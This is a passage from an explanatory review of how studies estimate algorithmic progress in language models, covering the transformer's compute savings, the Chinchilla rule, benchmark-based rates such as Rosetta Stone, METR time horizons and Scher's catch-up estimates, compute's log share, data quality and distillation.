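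These uncertainties make the exact multipliers unreliable, but the evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for any single multiplier. The gap grew about fourfold between the two losses the researchers compared, and savings from larger translation models are consistent with further growth.

### Other measurements of the transformer

The estimates below use different tests and different older designs, so they aren't measurements of exactly the same quantity.

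| Estimate | Where it applies | Saving from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured | About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 4.7-fold to 6.3-fold |
| Sanderson and colleagues, from published results | Translation models of 2017, about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20-fold to 50-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | English-to-French translation, 2014 to 2017 | 61-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated | 2017 compute | 91-fold |
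| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 10²² FLOP | 6.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2-fold |

The second row comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which used the results in the original transformer paper. The smaller of that paper's two transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and matched or beat an older translation model that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold saving. The second comparison probably exaggerates the transformer's advantage, because the older system was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of separately trained models and so uses a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy.

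Ho and colleagues' estimates are much lower at large scales and hardly grow between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP because of the form of their equation. They represented the transformer by multiplying the loss predicted for other designs by a single fitted number, which came out 4.6% below one. In the March version, the fitted loss falls with compute only as about C^−0.025, so lowering the loss by 4.6% has the same effect as using about 6.5 times as much compute. The equation uses the same exponents for all designs, which makes their curves almost parallel, so fitting it could not have revealed a gap that widens with scale.

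Their estimate is uncertain as well, with a 95% interval of 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. They attributed about 20% of the logarithmic gain from algorithms, or nearly two years of progress, to the transformer. In the scaling experiments, its share was more than 70%. Part of the difference may arise because transformers were adopted gradually, so the equation could count some of their effect as part of its yearly trend.

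The NeurIPS equation with separate exponents for transformers predicts slightly better, which hints that transformers and older designs have different slopes in the data of Ho and colleagues. But those data include too few older designs trained with large amounts of compute to measure the difference well.

The scaling paper credits Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold estimate for the transformer, but their estimate was 7.2-fold. The 60-fold figure probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold result, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example. It is much closer than 7.2-fold to the scaling paper's own 91-fold figure for 2017.

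### How much the Chinchilla rule saved

The Chinchilla rebalancing is another gain that depends on scale. It changes only how a developer divides compute between parameters and training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the compute saving without training any models. The researchers assume that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, work out the loss a developer would reach by following the recommendations of Kaplan and colleagues, and then calculate the least compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance. Kaplan's rule makes the number of parameters grow as C^0.73 and the training data as C^0.27, so it gives large models too little data. The next table applies the paper's formula at several scales.

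| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.8-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7-fold |
| 10²³ | 7.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 18-fold |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and diverge increasingly above it. The saving therefore varies with compute, but doesn't rise steadily with it.

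However, these figures apply to a developer who follows Kaplan's rule exactly, which real developers did not always do. For Gopher's training compute of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule gives roughly 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which is much closer to the best balance. At this scale, the formula gives a saving of about 13-fold over a model that follows the rule, but the same constants give about 4-fold over a model with Gopher's actual size and data.

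The saving also depends on the constants. The paper uses the original values from Hoffmann and colleagues. With the values that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a developer could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half its compute. Changing the constants alone therefore moves the saving across the whole 2-fold to 4-fold range that Ho and colleagues estimated. A small saving like this is more realistic than the 13-fold one for dividing up past progress, because it starts from a model that developers actually trained.

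### Innovations that need compute and innovations that do not

Sanderson and colleagues sorted innovations by whether their benefits depend on the scale of compute. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute. A compute-dependent innovation helps little at low compute, or even makes a model worse, but helps greatly at high compute. They stress that this is a continuum, with no particular amount of compute at which the benefits begin.

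Their compute-dependent group includes the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. The compute-independent group includes layer normalisation; rotary position encoding, which represents the order of words; and FlashAttention, which speeds up a transformer's calculations by moving less data within the chip.

Sanderson and colleagues tested this classification by training models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training GPT-style models. The compute-independent innovations together cut the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse than the baseline and the larger models about equal to it. This fits the expected pattern, but both sizes were small and neither showed a benefit from the compute-dependent innovations. The evidence for large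 gains at high compute comes from the published comparisons.

Those comparisons vary in quality. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, was about 11 times as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because it needed 2.8 million chip hours instead of 30.8 million. Chip hours are a rough measure of compute, and the two models differed in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. They prefer an estimate of 7 times, from an experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one used the same number of operations per token.

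*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a saving of at most 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, based on a different set of studies, and treats it as the same at every scale. The two papers disagree about both the size of this saving and whether it grows with scale. They also define efficiency differently. FlashAttention reduces training time and energy use but not the number of arithmetic operations, so it would not count as a gain in a study that measures compute in FLOP.

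The papers agree more closely on the older and smaller innovations. Both find that changes such as better normalisation also help small models, with a combined few-fold benefit. Both also classify the transformer as the main innovation whose benefit grows with compute.

### A rate that depends on the reference algorithm

If savings change with scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with an imagined series of models that all use the same algorithm, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts. Each model uses more compute than the last.

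These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because rising compute moves them further along the steeper curve. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who measures progress against an LSTM could keep reporting exponential gains for as long as compute grew, even though a developer who already used transformers would gain nothing from algorithms.

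The result of exactly zero depends on the assumption that mixtures of experts always reduce the compute needed 2-fold. If their advantage grows with compute, as Sanderson and colleagues argue, the rate measured against ordinary transformers would be positive, but it would still differ from the rate measured against LSTMs.

Halving times also depend on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. When an LSTM is compared with a transformer, a higher level gives a larger compute saving and a shorter halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar pattern for image classifiers near the best accuracy of the time.

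### What "algorithms gave 40%" can mean

In round numbers, the paper estimates that the same innovations improve on an LSTM 100-fold at small scale and 10,000-fold at the frontier. If physical compute grew a million-fold over the same period, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023, then effective compute, measured as the compute an LSTM would need, grew by ten orders of magnitude. Six of these came from compute and four from algorithms, which gives algorithms a log share of 40%.

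But only two of those four orders of magnitude were available at the original level of compute. The other two appeared because developers used the new algorithms in much larger training runs. If this joint gain is credited to compute instead, the algorithms' share is 20%.

Changing the unit from LSTM compute to transformer compute has the same effect, even though the models stay the same. If the curves are straight on a logarithmic graph, each tenfold increase in transformer compute is equivalent to 1.33 orders of magnitude of LSTM compute. Measured in transformer compute, total progress is therefore 7.5 orders of magnitude rather than ten. Physical compute still grew by six orders of magnitude, so it accounts for 80% of the progress and algorithms account for 20%.

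The claim that algorithms gave 40% of progress is therefore incomplete without a reference algorithm and a level of compute. In this example, more compute with the old algorithms would have produced 60% of the progress. Better algorithms with the old amount of compute would not have produced the other 40%, because half of that 40% required both.

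## Later estimates from broad capability scores

Ho and colleagues measured how well models published up to 2023 predicted text. Researchers who study newer models usually test them instead on tasks such as answering science questions, solving mathematical problems or writing software. A single test is useful for a few years at most, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all correctly. Several studies from 2025 therefore use a broader measure of capability, often a single score that combines many benchmarks, and relate it to training compute and release date.

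Most of the later central estimates put algorithmic progress between 3-fold and 16-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in the older study. If training compute grew fivefold a year, compute would account for between 37% and 59% of the combined growth, measured on a log scale.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

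score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for images, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 3, these models would score 18%, 49% and 84%.

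The method can compare two models that never took the same test if the results of other models connect the tests. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these connections would have been weak. They set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

The equation includes neither dates nor compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Among models that were the most capable when released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units.

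### From capability to a sixfold yearly gain

To separate algorithms from compute, the researchers used a second equation,

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, since a developer usually trains these with the same methods. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones.

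The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.116 units of capability, so a year of better algorithms added as much capability as about two and a half doublings of compute. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, with a halving time of just under five months.

The estimate depends on 12 Meta models from three families. The value of k was 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which imply yearly gains of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. When k is lower, less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

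They also tried other methods:

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Including distilled models | About 5-fold | – |
| Estimating k from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Fitting compute and date together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Comparing models of similar capability | About 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low, because a line fitted through all the models overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from newer models' better algorithms. Fitting compute and date together has the same weakness as Ho and colleagues' equation, because compute rose over time. The main method avoids these problems when estimating k, but it relies on very few models.

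### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

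The researchers estimated the effect of compute from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. They had directly measured time horizons only for the Llama models, which METR had tested less carefully than usual. They inferred the rest from benchmark scores.

In a rough calculation from their figures, a seven-month doubling time means the time horizon grew 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, that growth would take about a 14-fold yearly increase in effective compute. Physical compute supplied roughly a fourfold increase, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues report a 95% interval that corresponds to gains of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's later table of estimates lists the result as 3-fold.

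In this calculation, algorithmic progress is the growth that physical compute does not explain, so an error in the estimated growth of compute changes both contributions. If physical compute had grown fivefold, algorithms would account for only a 2.7-fold gain.

The exponent is uncertain too. In the two families, the benefit of extra compute appeared to level off among the largest models. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, instead of giving the larger models more. When the researchers adjusted for this, a straight line on a logarithmic graph fitted better, but some levelling off remained. If compute does help less at large scale, algorithms must have contributed more than 3.5-fold among the most capable models.

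### Catching up with earlier models

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already had. Scher (2025) measured it directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

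For each of a series of scores, Scher found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the score. The median yearly fall across all the scores was 16-fold, a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted average that favored the scores Scher considered more reliable was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

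The results for individual scores vary enormously:

| Minimum score | Models used to fit the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1-fold |

The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with much less. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the compute needed to reach this score falls about 3,300-fold a year. Leaving out the score of 45 would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but hardly change the median, so the median is the better summary.

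Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone study, argued in the comments on Scher's post that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. Shah first attributed the high estimate to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were similar, with Scher expecting a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for a score of 65 and Shah expecting about 13-fold.

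The Rosetta Stone study's direct comparison, which gave a median of 10-fold, has the same weakness. It grouped models into bands 0.3 units of capability wide, each containing 6 to 12 models. One band gave a yearly fall of 3-fold and another 400-fold. With a k of 0.168, a sixfold increase in compute raises capability by about the full width of a band. A later model near the bottom of a band can therefore look several times more efficient than an earlier one near the top, even if algorithms did not improve.

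Scher's method has a similar problem, because it counts any model that reaches or exceeds a score. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably passed some of these scores earlier with less compute, but they are missing from the data because they had no compute estimates or index scores. Starting the lines for the lower scores with a model as large as GPT-4 makes the later reductions in compute look too big.

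### Progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress can differ from progress at the frontier, the best capability that anyone has reached. To divide the improvement in the best models between compute and algorithms, we need to know how much those models gained from better algorithms, not how much compute a smaller developer later needed to match them.

Catching up may be faster because developers can use an existing model to produce training data for a smaller one, and they know from its success that the result is possible. They may also learn some of the methods behind it. But Scher points out that if returns to extra compute diminish quickly at the frontier, a better algorithm there could be worth a very large increase in compute.

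The available estimates suggest that progress is slower at the frontier. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 6-fold a year, is for the most capable models. The rate was 9-fold for models with the best algorithms for their time, whatever their capability. With k estimated from all models, the two rates were 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only moderate evidence, but it is a reason not to use Scher's 16-fold or 57-fold for the frontier without adjustment.

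Catch-up progress is slower when measured against a much older target. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. The post attributes about a sixfold reduction to cheaper hardware. The remaining reduction of about 100-fold works out to 1.9-fold a year, but some of it came from using the chips more fully, which does not reduce the number of operations. This is one comparison at a very small scale, where designs whose benefits grow with compute would save relatively little.

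### Scores that developers can train for

Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and test questions can end up in training data. If newer models benefit more from this than older ones did, algorithmic progress will appear faster than it was. Shah gave both as reasons to think Scher's estimate was too high.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether models appear more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. It divided recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had published results and those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large.

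Even so, a gap of 0.12 units is as large as the gain from doubling compute. If the gap had built up in one year, a true 3-fold gain would have looked like a 6-fold gain. Over two years, it would have multiplied each year's apparent gain by about 1.4. The test could also miss part of the effect, since training for one mathematics benchmark may raise scores on others that nobody reports.

Reasoning models also complicate these estimates, because they produce long chains of working before they answer, and training compute doesn't include the extra computation this takes each time they run. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B also used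 many more tokens in its answers and cost more to run on the tests.

### Why falling prices measure something else

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, according to passages that Scher quotes. The researchers then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. This left a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms.

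That figure resembles the 3-fold rate of Ho and colleagues, but it describes the computation needed to run a model, not to train it. The two can move in opposite directions. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on three times as much text, running the model takes half as many operations per token, but training it takes 1.5 times as many. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to small models that learn from larger ones. The agreement between the two rates is therefore not evidence that either is right, and the rate from prices cannot be converted into a share of progress.

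Prices per token fell even faster, by a median of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold in Scher's calculation. But newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. The per-token rates don't reflect this, whereas *The Price of Progress* counts the cost of the whole answer.

### Compute's share since 2023

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed most of these estimates and judged that efficiency was improving about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate covers all training compute, including compute used after pre-training. Ho stressed that the figure was uncertain and might change from one day to the next.

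The next table converts the rates to log shares, assuming that training compute grew fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the leading language models since 2020. The shares are calculated from the published rates and are not results of the studies.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute's log share | Share across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models up to 2023 | 3-fold | 59% | 28–80% |
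| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 56% | 31–71% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 47% | 29–100% |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 41% | 29–70% |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 37% | – |
| Scher's overall judgement | 20-fold | 35% | 23–70% |

Scher's rates measure catch-up progress, so the last two rows probably understate compute's share at the frontier. The other estimates are not independent, because several use Epoch AI's compute figures and most could share the selection bias that Whitfill described.

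The Rosetta Stone study also allows a direct check of compute's share without an outside figure for compute growth. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.30. Compute therefore contributed about 0.25 units a year, or 46%, close to the 47% in the table. Capability in this study rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the log share and the Shapley share are equal.

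The older estimate that compute accounted for two-thirds of progress may not apply to these years, even if algorithms kept improving at the same speed. That estimate is consistent with the growth in language models' compute between 2017 and 2024, which was 9.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year instead, the same algorithmic progress would make compute's share 59%.

Algorithmic progress may also have sped up. In the Rosetta Stone study, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. Fivefold growth in compute would have added about 0.27 units a year in both periods, which is 77% of the earlier rise but 39% of the later one. The researchers link the faster progress to reasoning models, although the estimated change came some months before the first of these appeared. The evidence for a sudden change is weak, because they also found an acceleration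 in 38% of cases when they ran their method on simulations that had none.

Compute could also matter more than its log share suggests, because the experiments behind better algorithms need compute too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes this, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. If researchers' labour also matters, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45%. Both figures follow from the model's assumptions about research and are not measured effects.

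### Differences between developers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives compute a larger role at the frontier. Its researchers, at MIT, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, none of them reasoning models. They used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and divided it into four parts:

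log-odds = effect of compute + effect of period + effect of developer + remainder.

The period effect represents progress that all developers shared, and the remainder includes everything particular to a single model.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Shared progress raised them by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. This is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the estimated gain had already reached 0.70 by the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after the middle of 2024.

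The result also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The next table uses the paper's coefficients for four samples. Only the 7.5-fold gain is the paper's own figure. The yearly rates are approximate, and the shares again assume fivefold yearly growth in compute.

| Models | Effect of ten times the compute | Shared gain in efficiency | Gain per year | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
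| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 77% |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 83% |
| The 61 of these with more compute | 0.47 | 51-fold | 11-fold | 40% |

Extra compute helped less than half as much among the models with more compute as among the others, so each improvement in algorithms was equivalent to a larger increase in compute. These higher-compute models are the sample closest to the frontier, and their 11-fold rate is close to Ho's judgement. In the two middle rows, the shared gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

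Developers also differed in efficiency. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The estimated advantages for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Among major developers, the smallest model to reach a modest score of 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. Including small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

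The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. That share refers to the level of a top model's score, not to the improvement from one top model to the next. To measure the improvement, the researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The log-odds rose by 2.5, whereas greater compute alone would have raised them by 2.9. Shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta together added 1.0, but GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

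On a log scale, the 5,000-fold increase in compute between these two models accounts for 81% of the progress, and the 7.5-fold shared gain accounts for the rest. Llama 2 70B is a poor starting point for the frontier because GPT-4 was already available in 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used about 26 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-4, compute grew about 190-fold, which lowers its share to 72%. Replacing the 7.5-fold gain with the 51-fold shared gain from the larger models would lower it further, to 57%.

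These figures also rely on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which the researchers describe as very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without the site's estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. In this version, compute grew about 80-fold, and its log share was 68%. The researchers still describe scale as the main source of frontier progress here, but the published contributions add up to 1.2 while the table gives a total of 2.5, so they don't give a reliable share of the improvement.

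Compute accounts for more than the whole gain when a comparison ends with GPT-4.5, but growth in training compute may account for none of the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its capability score was 0.56 units higher. With the Rosetta Stone study's average k, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times as much compute to improve that much. If GPT-5 did use less, none of the improvement came from growth in training compute, though GPT-5 also uses more compute to produce its answers.

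Reliably estimating the split between compute and algorithms at the frontier would require knowing the training compute of many frontier models. Developers of closed models rarely publish it, so it is hard to extend these estimates to the leading models of 2026.

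## What the estimates count as algorithmic progress

All of these studies measure algorithmic progress indirectly. Researchers record each model's training compute, or its size and amount of training data, estimate how much of the improvement these explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, the effect of publication date includes everything that makes a newer model better than an older one with the same number of parameters and training tokens.

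That remainder includes new designs such as the transformer, better training text, help from larger models and, in the newer studies, much of what developers do after pre-training. In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because many of the gains may have come from data.

### Better data or better use of data

The scaling law counts training tokens regardless of quality, so a page of spam adds as much to D as a page of a textbook. If developers replace the spam with textbooks, the loss falls while D stays the same, and the fitted equation shows an increase in effective data, just as it would if they had invented a method that learned more from each page. Ho and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. In their image study, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate data's share of progress separately, but they measure data by the number of images, so better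 images would still count as algorithmic progress.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress since about 2022 is progress in data. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure old forum posts better, but tests of models don't cover that material.

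The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Millidge calls the argument "theoretically just vibes" and supports it mainly with experience in the field. Spending on data provides some indirect evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. These sums suggest that developers expect better data to help, but they don't show how much compute it saves.

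Ho finds the argument plausible partly because known changes in design seem too small to explain the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's estimated rate of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between them, yet their designs are not very different. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that transformers' steeper scaling curves could explain some of this. Ho thinks both explanations matter but is not convinced that together they account for the measured gains, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

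### Testing old and new data

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment close to this. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. All the models used the same tokenizer, and the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

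| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Better model recipes | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Both together | 1.57-fold | About 15-fold |

The researchers give the first two totals for training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 15-fold total comes from compounding their yearly rate over six years. They describe the data gains as 3.24 times as large as the recipe gains, but 3.24 is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the sum of the two separate gains.

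The researchers also conclude that the gains hardly interact, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute figures fit this poorly, since independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, about three times the measured joint gain of 15-fold. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, they overlap substantially, and data's Shapley share of the joint gain is about 72%. Either calculation supports Millidge, at least for small models and these tests.

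Better data might matter less in larger training runs. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may benefit from a bigger collection even if its average quality is lower. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more often. Some design improvements, by contrast, help only at large scale or make large training runs possible. However, the experiment may understate the effect of data because it left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which are central to Millidge's argument.

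Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText in this experiment. The benchmarks mostly use ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's extra material may not have helped.

For the same reason, the 66% share may not apply to the older language-model estimates, which are based on loss. In the forum discussion *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one participant argued that better data is especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks but may have little effect on loss-based estimates. The effect on loss depends on how closely the new data resemble the test text. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources lowered one model's perplexity on WikiText by about a third, but adding better mathematics problems would probably lower it much less.

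The experiments with LSTMs and transformers accounted for all but about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold gain. Another possible argument against Millidge is that data therefore contributed at most threefold. One of the paper's researchers rejected this reading in the same discussion, saying that they had never claimed data made up the gap and that they measured efficiency only by loss.

The nanoGPT speedrun is better evidence that design still matters. It is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. A participant in the discussion put the improvement at more than tenfold. Because the dataset is fixed, better data cannot explain that gain. However, some of it came from running the chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the number of operations.

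It can be hard to tell why one published model needs less compute than another. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better training settings could also explain the difference.

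### Distillation and the missing teacher

When a small model is trained by distillation from a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. The small model then appears to have needed very little compute to perform well, and this looks like algorithmic progress.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than its teacher, Google's BERT. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, which is 97% of BERT's score of 79.5. According to an article that Ho co-wrote, training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

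Suppose that training BERT took 100 units of compute, and training DistilBERT with BERT as its teacher took another 3. Counting only the 3 units gives an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency, but it omits the 100 units needed to train the teacher first. The next table divides the teacher's compute equally among all the students trained from it.

| How the teacher is counted | Compute per student | Apparent gain |
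|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 33-fold |
| Shared by 100 students | 4 | 25-fold |
| Shared by 10 students | 13 | 7.7-fold |
| Charged to one student | 103 | None |

Distillation can therefore reduce total compute when many students share a teacher, or when developers need the teacher for other purposes anyway. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, gives separate recipes for an existing teacher and for one that still needs training, and finds that distillation has the advantage when a teacher already exists or serves many students.

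Besides training DistilBERT on BERT's outputs, Sanh and colleagues copied every second layer of BERT into it before training. Starting from random values instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT. Much of DistilBERT's performance thus came from parameters already learned in training BERT.

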